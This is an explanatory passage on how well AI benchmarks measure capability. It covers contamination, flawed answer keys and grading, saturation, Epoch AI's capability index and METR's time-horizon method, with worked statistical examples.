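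Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark creators support such claims. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, nearly all from 2020 to 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. Automatic screening reduced these to 522. A group of 29 experts reviewed those, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

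Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the ability they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the articles had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and just 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other 84% can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who independently assessed the same articles agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

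Defining an ability doesn't guarantee that a test can separate it from other abilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If reasoning tests measure reasoning and knowledge tests measure knowledge, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Often, the rankings were about equally similar in both cases, so a developer can't use these scores to tell whether a new model has improved at reasoning in particular. Reasoning and knowledge may still be different abilities, because better models tend to be better at most things, which can make the rankings similar, and Desai and colleagues did not correct for that.

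### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, undermines the generalisation step. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, is especially exposed to it. In each of its 500 problems, the model reads a description of a bug or missing feature in a public Python project and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The projects, and the fixes that human programmers wrote, are all online.

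In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues tested four models on disguised versions of these projects. They reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions (QuerySet could become LedgerSuite), changed the order of the code and rewrote the part near the bug. The software behaved as before and still contained the bug. The models' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

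Unfamiliar names might simply have made the code harder to work with. Chen and colleagues tested this by disguising problems that had appeared only after the models' release. The models needed more steps to solve the disguised versions but succeeded as often as they had on the originals. This is good evidence that familiarity had raised the scores on the older problems. The full effect may be larger, because a model might still recognise a disguised problem.

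Newer and stronger models also reproduce existing code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had models build whole programs from a specification and measured what share of the 12-token sequences in each model's code also occurred in the original public code. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks. Eight other models never did, so standard phrases that every programmer uses can't explain the overlap.

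*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found more direct evidence in base models. Researchers gave four of them a few solved examples and a question, and let them keep writing after the answer. Any base model will continue with more questions in the same format, but Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the actual next questions from the benchmark, and in one case reproduced a typo. It wrote out 96% of the HumanEval programming problems along with their reference solutions, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

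The researchers then recalculated the scores, giving no credit for any question that a model had reproduced. ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The penalty is harsh, since a model could have solved some of those questions without seeing them before. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 4%, which surely understates its programming ability. But the method counts only exact copies, so it misses any question that a model remembers in different words.

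### Wrong answers and faulty grading

A benchmark can also understate what a model can do if its official answers are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, but they are very unevenly distributed. In virology, reviewers found problems in 57% of the questions they sampled, and about a third had a wrong official answer. The virology score was therefore very little help in judging whether a model could assist with biological weapons.

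Harder tests can have even more errors, perhaps because fewer people can check them. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI released a new version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

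Faulty grading can be worse still. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics experts audited 152 cases from three benchmarks built from public sources. They blamed 148 on the benchmark or the grading program and only four on the models. After they removed flawed questions and corrected the grading, the models' scores, which had averaged below 50%, rose by an average of 46 percentage points, to between 84.8% and 94.6%.

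The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified. The "Verified" refers to an earlier repair. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500 that seemed fair. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on those as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

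- In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem's tests failed any program that lacked a function called get_annotation, a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
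- The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark (82 of 500). A model that relied only on the descriptions would therefore struggle to score above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. A model that had memorized the original fixes could score higher, because those fixes meet the hidden tests' requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the description didn't ask for and correctly identified the software version that introduced it. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems.

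OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. The best success rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, because the sound ones are only 70% of the benchmark. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

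Reviewers disagree on how many tasks are faulty. OpenAI's AI-assisted review counted 27.4% as broken, while its human engineers counted 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full benchmark that classed 15% to 24% of tasks as unsolvable, a narrower category than broken.

### Testing setup and selective reporting

Two testers can get very different results from the same model on the same benchmark. According to a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, in early 2025 OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of 32% for its o3-mini model and Epoch AI reported 11%. Tools, computing time and the number of attempts can all affect a score, so a published figure means little without a description of the setup.

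The format of the answers can matter as much as the subject of the questions. Among tests of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format was about twice as strong as a shared subject at predicting how similarly two benchmarks ranked models. They also compared their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large study that showed models a few worked examples before each question, while they showed none. On ten benchmarks the rankings mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four where a model had to write an answer that exactly matched the key, the average was only 0.25. Only three models appeared in both studies, so these figures are rough, but they are consistent with answer format affecting rankings.

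A developer also chooses which results to publish, and outsiders can't see the others. There are many benchmarks to choose from. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. Suppose a new model is as good as its rival, and chance decides which one scores higher on each of 20 benchmarks. The new model will lead on about ten. If the developer publishes only those, the new model will appear better at everything.

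Desai and colleagues note that companies' release reports often measure social bias only by accuracy on a benchmark called BBQ. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason poorly. The ranking of the 53 models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. If a developer publishes only this score, it and its customers could therefore mistake better reasoning for less bias.

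### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. This happened to MMLU. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and that companies have largely stopped reporting the results. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions meant to succeed MMLU, is moving toward saturation too. The best model scored 13.4% when the test came out in early 2025 and 44.7% by April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, using tools, scored 78.7% on a version of the test's physics questions in which experts had corrected the errors they found.

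Cybersecurity tests became outdated especially fast. The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) reports that models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 easily solve older tests made up of scripted hacking puzzles. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said its agents beat every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests useless. Slater sells an alternative to them, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026 also warns that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

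Replacing these tests is expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a request to the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that to do this responsibly, the company would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. At those prices, the flaws alone for a 50-flaw test would cost $2.5 million to $5 million.

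Differences between models that score near the maximum are also hard to detect, because the models miss so few questions. Suppose one model's true success rate is 99.3% and another's is 99.8%. On a test of 200 questions, the first will get 198.6 right on average and the second 199.6, a difference of one question. In about 38% of such tests, the weaker model would do at least as well as the stronger one. Yet the weaker model fails 3.5 times as often, which over 10,000 tasks would mean about 70 failures instead of 20.

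A tester would need about 2,800 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The answer key would also have to be nearly perfect, because wrong official answers to 0.5% of the questions would affect the scores by as much as the difference itself.

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation across 60 benchmarks. They took the gap between the best and the fifth-best score on each benchmark, divided it by an estimate of its statistical uncertainty, and converted the result (R) into an index:

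S = exp(−R²)

If the top five models have identical scores, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or higher as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant, but the figure for newer benchmarks shows that a benchmark may stop being useful within two years. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated.

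The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the index treats uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate. A test with 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. If the top models score around 90% on such a test, the index would rate it highly saturated even with a gap of 4.5 points, although ordinary statistics can detect a gap of less than 3 points. When they used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changed little, so the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

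### How far the repairs reach

Keeping a test private makes contamination less likely, but it doesn't prevent saturation if models really are getting better. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only four of the 60 were private, too few to settle the question. Privacy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for errors.

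Regularly adding new questions reduces contamination without requiring the same secrecy, and it made the control experiment by Chen and colleagues possible. But they note that such benchmarks remain small and cover a limited range of problems. New questions can also include material that models have already seen. *BenchChecker* (2026) looked for signs of memorisation in 580 software projects that were newer than the training data of the three models tested. It flagged between 68 and 82 projects, depending on the model. About 29 of those could be false alarms, given the statistical threshold of 5%. The rest probably reuse older code or documentation from the models' training data.

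Problems that nobody has solved offer stronger protection, because when the test is created there is no answer for a model to have memorised and no answer key that could be wrong. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. Models therefore have plenty of room to improve, but so far the test can hardly distinguish between weaker ones. The approach also works only where a computer can check the result, which rules out most professional work. Even a result that passes an automatic check isn't necessarily useful, which is a particular problem with code.

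Auditing individual questions can fix errors in the scoring step, and AI has made this less work. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions where at least half of the models gave the same supposedly wrong answer. Of about 1,000 flagged questions checked, 238 had a wrong official answer and 653 had a right one. Flagging therefore saves reviewers a lot of work, but it can't replace them. It also misses wrong official answers that most models have memorised. Similarly, an audit that covers only the problems a model fails, like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, won't find tests that are too easy to pass.

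Developers can also screen their own results. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic checked three SWE-bench tests for problems that Claude Opus 4.7 might have memorised and excluded those problems from its headline scores. Memorisation is then less likely to inflate the scores, but they are harder to compare with those of a company that counts every problem or screens differently.

The best argument for imperfect benchmarks is that they often rank models correctly even when the scores themselves are wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2019 study in which researchers followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that developers had spent years optimising for. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the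 corrections to FrontierMath raised scores but left rankings broadly similar.

Unclear questions and wrong official answers usually affect all models about equally, so rankings are robust to them. Contamination may affect models unequally because it depends on what each developer put into the training data, as ERNIE's fall from first place to last shows. *The Price of Intelligence* ranked 496 models by combining benchmarks, with and without six benchmarks that had shown signs consistent with contamination. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.998, which offers some reassurance for large comparisons. But a correlation across hundreds of models mostly reflects the large differences between weak and strong ones, so it could stay that high even if the five best models changed places.

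## Putting general ability on a single scale

If every benchmark has faults, combining many of them might average the faults out. Epoch AI's capability index combines benchmarks into one number, and METR's time horizon also sums up a model in one number. People often read both as measures of general ability, although METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Whether either number can measure general ability depends on what "general ability" means.

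### What general ability could be

One meaning of general ability comes from research on people. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test also tends to do well on puzzles and mental arithmetic. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a common factor called g, which underlies IQ scores. A common factor describes how members of a group differ, so it can't reveal anything that they all lack. If no model could remember yesterday's conversation, every model would get the same score on a memory test, and the common factor would be the same as if they all had perfect memories.

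François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can increase a program's skill by giving it more training data. A program that has practised ten million games of chess may beat someone who has played a thousand, but the person learned far more from each game. Chollet's test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, therefore uses puzzles that are meant to be new to whoever attempts them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid.

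In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power, so the higher score is not evidence of greater efficiency. A harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does much better than earlier models on both versions even without writing out its reasoning, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. However, the tests measure efficient learning only if the puzzles are unfamiliar. If a developer has trained a model on thousands of similar puzzles, a high score may only reflect that training.

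In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Based on a standard theory of human abilities, they divide cognition into ten domains, such as reading and writing, mathematics, and memory storage, and give each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both scored roughly zero on storing new long-term memories. The equal weighting is a choice, and it means a model with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage would score 90%, even though few employers would keep a person who couldn't remember the previous day's work.

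These definitions can give different results for the same model. Suppose a developer trains a new model by the old method on ten times as much text. Its benchmark scores will probably rise, raising its position on the common factor. But it may be no better at learning from a few examples, and it still won't remember anything from one day to the next. Because of problems like this, *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, argues that evaluators should state their assumptions about capability. Epoch AI's index assumes a common factor, which its designers acknowledge is a simplification.

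### From many scores to one number

Epoch AI's method resembles item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. Its basic formula is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the score the formula predicts, θ is the model's ability, and b is the difficulty of the test. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope a sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases, so a test with a high slope separates models sharply, but only over a narrow range of abilities.

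Suppose model A has an ability of 1 and model B an ability of 2, and both take two tests:

| Test | Difficulty (b) | Slope (a) | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0 | 1 | 73% | 88% |
| Hard | 2 | 2 | 12% | 50% |

The gap of one unit in ability is worth 15 percentage points on the easy test and 38 on the hard one.

In practice, Epoch AI knows only the scores and has to infer the abilities, difficulties and slopes from them. The example has four scores and six unknowns (two of each). But the scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI can fix two of the unknowns by convention. If it sets the easy test's difficulty to 0 and slope to 1, a model's ability is ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is its score on that test. This gives 1 for model A and 2 for model B. On the hard test, the same expression gives −2 for A and 0 for B. The expression rises by 2 between models whose abilities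 differ by 1, so the hard test's slope is 2. It equals zero at B's ability, so the test's difficulty is 2.

Now suppose a newer model, C, takes only the hard test and scores 88%, which puts its ability at 3. An old model, D, takes only the easy test and scores 27%, which puts its ability at −1. C and D have no test in common, but we can still tell that they are four units apart because A and B took both tests. Any error in A's or B's scores therefore affects the comparison. If B had scored 55% on the hard test instead of 50%, C's estimated ability would be 2.8.

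In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula of this kind to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had been tested on every benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, and fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated ability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

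The public index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and a more convenient scale. The scale seems to be set by two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 points and GPT-5 at exactly 150, since Epoch AI's results table gives no margin of error for either. They are 0.84 apart on the original scale, so one point equals about 0.04 on that scale.

The method takes little work because it reuses existing results, but any faults in those results carry over. It uses a model's average score on each benchmark rather than its results on individual questions, which makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any information. They also suspect that the index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since hardly any models do well on them yet.

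Anthropic calculates its own version from internal as well as public benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. For the four OpenAI models whose losses and Anthropic scores appear earlier in this discussion of measurement, the two versions are nevertheless close:

| Model | Epoch AI's index | Anthropic's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 128.3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.2 | 137 |
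| o1 | 142.3 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 149 |

Both versions rank the models in the same order, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 18 points on one and 22 on the other. A different choice of benchmarks made the same improvement look about a fifth larger.

### Measuring ability in hours

An index value of 150 means little by itself, whereas most people have some idea of what a two-hour task involves. To obtain a time horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do its tasks as fast as they can. It records the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Then it runs the model on each task six times and checks the results for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

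P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, P is the model's chance of success, and β is how steeply P falls each time the task length doubles. The horizon, h, is the task length at which P is 50%. Epoch AI's index uses the same formula, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing humans, while Epoch AI infers it from the scores.

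For example, if h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the model should succeed on 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 12 minutes. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks and be very sensitive to broken ones.

A horizon of two hours means that a model has a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans two hours (METR, 2026). Readers often misread it as the time a model can work alone, but the model usually finishes much sooner. The human times are for people new to each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers, who would take longer than someone already familiar with the project.

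METR's original analysis, from March 2025, used 170 tasks and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revised set of 228 tasks, on which the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, so the ratio between them rose from 26 to 61.

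### The ceiling on the time horizon

The curve locates the 50% point well only if there are many tasks on both sides of it. Early in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes. But *How to game the METR plot* notes that it succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, so the raw results suggested a higher 50% point. Its failure on every task of two to four hours pulled the whole curve down. The same post counts 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models, and argues against drawing conclusions about the AI race from so few.

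Adding long tasks helped for a while. The revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and this reduced the upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the rest would take them. If those estimates are twice as high as they should be, so are the horizons of models whose 50% point falls among the long tasks.

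By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly exhausted the task set, which is why the interval Cotra quoted for it was very wide. Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older ones less. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A developer with a model at that level could tell that it was very capable, but not whether its horizon was closer to two working days or two weeks.

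The update by Kinniment and colleagues in November extended the range. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold each year. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with about a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 would have given less than 20 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so progress was close to the top of Cotra's range, although the new result comes from different tasks.

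ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but the horizons were less stable. METR's averages leave out failed human attempts, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's timings were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

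An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grows with task length changes the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, an ordinary expert would need longer than the recorded times for those tasks, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

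*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which the model must answer without written reasoning. Its 50% horizon under that restriction is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because this set of tasks is also nearly saturated. An earlier analysis using the same tasks projected that such horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028. This measurement gives some support to Pachocki's observation about ability without written reasoning.

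### When a model's abilities are uneven

A single number works best for models with similar strengths and weaknesses. Suppose an index has ten tests with the same difficulty (0) and slope (1). Eight are about mathematics, and two check whether a model notices and repairs its own mistakes. A model scores 95% on each mathematics test and 20% on each of the other two. Its average is 80%, and the ability that best fits its results is 1.39. A model that scored 80% on all ten tests would get the same ability. If the index had five tests of each kind, the uneven model's ability would fall to 0.30, even though the model had not changed.

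The weakness would matter a great deal in practice. Two models might each make a mistake on 5% of steps, but one repairs nine mistakes out of ten and the other repairs one out of ten. If any unrepaired mistake ruins the task, the first model would succeed 90% of the time on a 20-step task and the second 40%. On a 100-step task, the rates would be 61% and 1%. An index built mostly from short questions would miss nearly all of this difference. METR's horizon should catch more of it, because long tasks leave more opportunities for errors. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems.

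Real models are uneven in less extreme ways. Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with the scores predicted from its index value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. In a separate analysis of essentially the same data, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two factors explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is close to general ability. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

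Developers can deal with this kind of unevenness by publishing separate indexes for coding, mathematics and so on, as Epoch AI has begun to do, but an index still misses any ability that its benchmarks don't test. In one of the judgement tasks in METR's November update, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. A model could therefore have a horizon of a week on tasks that a computer can check and still be a poor judge of which research direction to pursue. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

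### Whether long tasks are just longer

Measuring difficulty in time makes sense if longer tasks are harder for models mainly because they are longer, but METR's own results show that much besides length affects difficulty. GPT-5 has a horizon of roughly two and a quarter hours. It made six attempts at each task that takes people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined its chances, it would have succeeded about half the time on each task, and its six attempts would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of tasks, rather than two-thirds.

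Some other feature of the tasks must decide most of these outcomes, possibly the specialised knowledge they require. The shortest tasks in METR's collection are single steps in software work, while many of the longest involve machine learning research, so longer tasks tend to require more expertise as well as more sustained work. A rising horizon therefore reflects some mixture of knowledge, problem-solving and the ability to keep a long piece of work on track. To find out which of these has improved, a developer would need tasks that vary in length but are otherwise alike.

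METR doesn't count a collection of short tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. In a long task, later steps have to depend on earlier ones. But many projects that take people months also involve working with others, which a self-contained task can't include. The meaning of a time horizon could change again as it grows from weeks to months.

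The relationship between length and difficulty is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

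This makes part of METR's chart misleading as a record of progress. A small improvement could move a model across the flat stretch and increase its horizon tenfold. Fithian's method predicted more accurately which tasks a model would solve, and it can convert one kind of scale into the other. But the conversion is based on the tasks in this collection, so METR would have to estimate it again whenever it adds longer ones.

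### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

Fithian's result is one case of a more general problem. An ordinal scale only puts things in order, as finishing places in a race do. On an interval scale, equal steps also represent equal differences. Celsius is an interval scale, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Measuring how fast AI is improving, or whether progress is speeding up, requires an interval scale.

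The case that capability scales are only ordinal starts from the formula for the index. Replace each ability θ with its exponential, φ = exp(θ), and each difficulty b with δ = exp(b). The formula becomes

P = φᵃ/(φᵃ + δᵃ)

The rescaled version predicts exactly the same scores as the original, but models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 now have abilities of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Two equal steps have become steps of 4.7 and 12.7. No benchmark result could show which version is right, because both fit every result equally well. The original has equal steps only because its designers chose a particular curve to link ability to scores.

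METR's time horizon, measured in hours, has grown exponentially, while the rise in Epoch AI's index is closer to a straight line. These are largely the same trend, because the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in line with the index. Some people who disagree about whether AI is improving steadily or explosively may only be looking at different axes.

Taking hours literally as units of ability leads to odd conclusions. Cotra gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Measured in hours, that step is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but measured in doublings, it is only about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Doublings seem closer to how people experienced the models, but this judgement rests on impressions, and someone who pays for labour by the hour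 could reasonably prefer to measure in hours.

Differences between scores on the index are no easier to interpret. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon, in minutes, is about exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is ability on their original scale. By this formula, a gain of ten points on the public index multiplies the horizon by about 4.7, which would take a model from 4 minutes to 19, or from 3 hours to 14. An employer might barely notice the first change, but the second could affect which jobs the model can do.

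The scores are also less certain near the bottom of the scale. Meta's LLaMA-7B has 91 points, with a confidence interval from 66 to 101, and the much larger LLaMA-65B has 109, with an interval from 90 to 114. The intervals overlap despite a gap of almost 18 points. Gemini 3 Pro's interval is only 7 points wide, partly because newer models often have results on more of the tests that suit their level. A ten-point gap is good evidence of a difference between two recent models but weak evidence of a difference between two old ones.

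### What the scales can predict

One argument for these scales is that they predict results that were not used to calculate them. Epoch AI's index does not include METR's tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula for predicting METR's horizon from the index, using about 60% of the models that METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, accounted for 75% on its own, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

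Putting index values into the formula shows where it does well and where it fails:

| Model | Horizon predicted from the index | METR's estimate, original tasks | METR's estimate, revised tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 minutes | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes | 101 minutes |
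| o3 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |

For the OpenAI models, the predictions differ from METR's estimates by about as much as the two sets of estimates differ from each other. For both Claude models, the formula predicts a horizon that is much too short. This fits with Burnham's finding, since METR's tasks are mostly about software and the index only partly reflects the Claude models' unusual strength in it. The formula may have been fitted using some of these models, so the table illustrates the fit but does not test it independently.

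The 85% figure is less impressive than it might seem, because nearly everything about AI models has improved with time, and any two measures that rise from year to year will be correlated. Predicting differences between models released in the same month would be a harder test. A measure can also predict well but fail other checks. *One Capability or Many* (2026) examined benchmarks of economically useful work and found that structural and predictive tests of their validity gave conflicting results.

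Still, successful predictions are good evidence that the index measures something real. They can't show whether its steps are equal, because the stretched version of the scale would make the same predictions with a suitably adjusted formula. For many purposes this doesn't matter. Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark. A developer can use them to judge which tests will still distinguish its next model from its last one, without deciding whether the steps are equal.

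### Whether progress has sped up

Claims that progress is accelerating depend much more on the spacing of the scale. Anthropic's index rose by about 15.5 points a year until Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. Anthropic calculated that growth had nearly doubled if the change began with Opus 4.5, and more than quadrupled if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure relies almost entirely on one model. Opus 4.7, released a few days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

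Seven months later, with more data, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

A smooth change of scale can turn a straight trend into a gradual curve, as the exponential version of the index does, but it can't create an abrupt change in slope. An abrupt change is therefore better evidence of a real acceleration than a curve that slowly steepens, as long as the change doesn't come from the tests.

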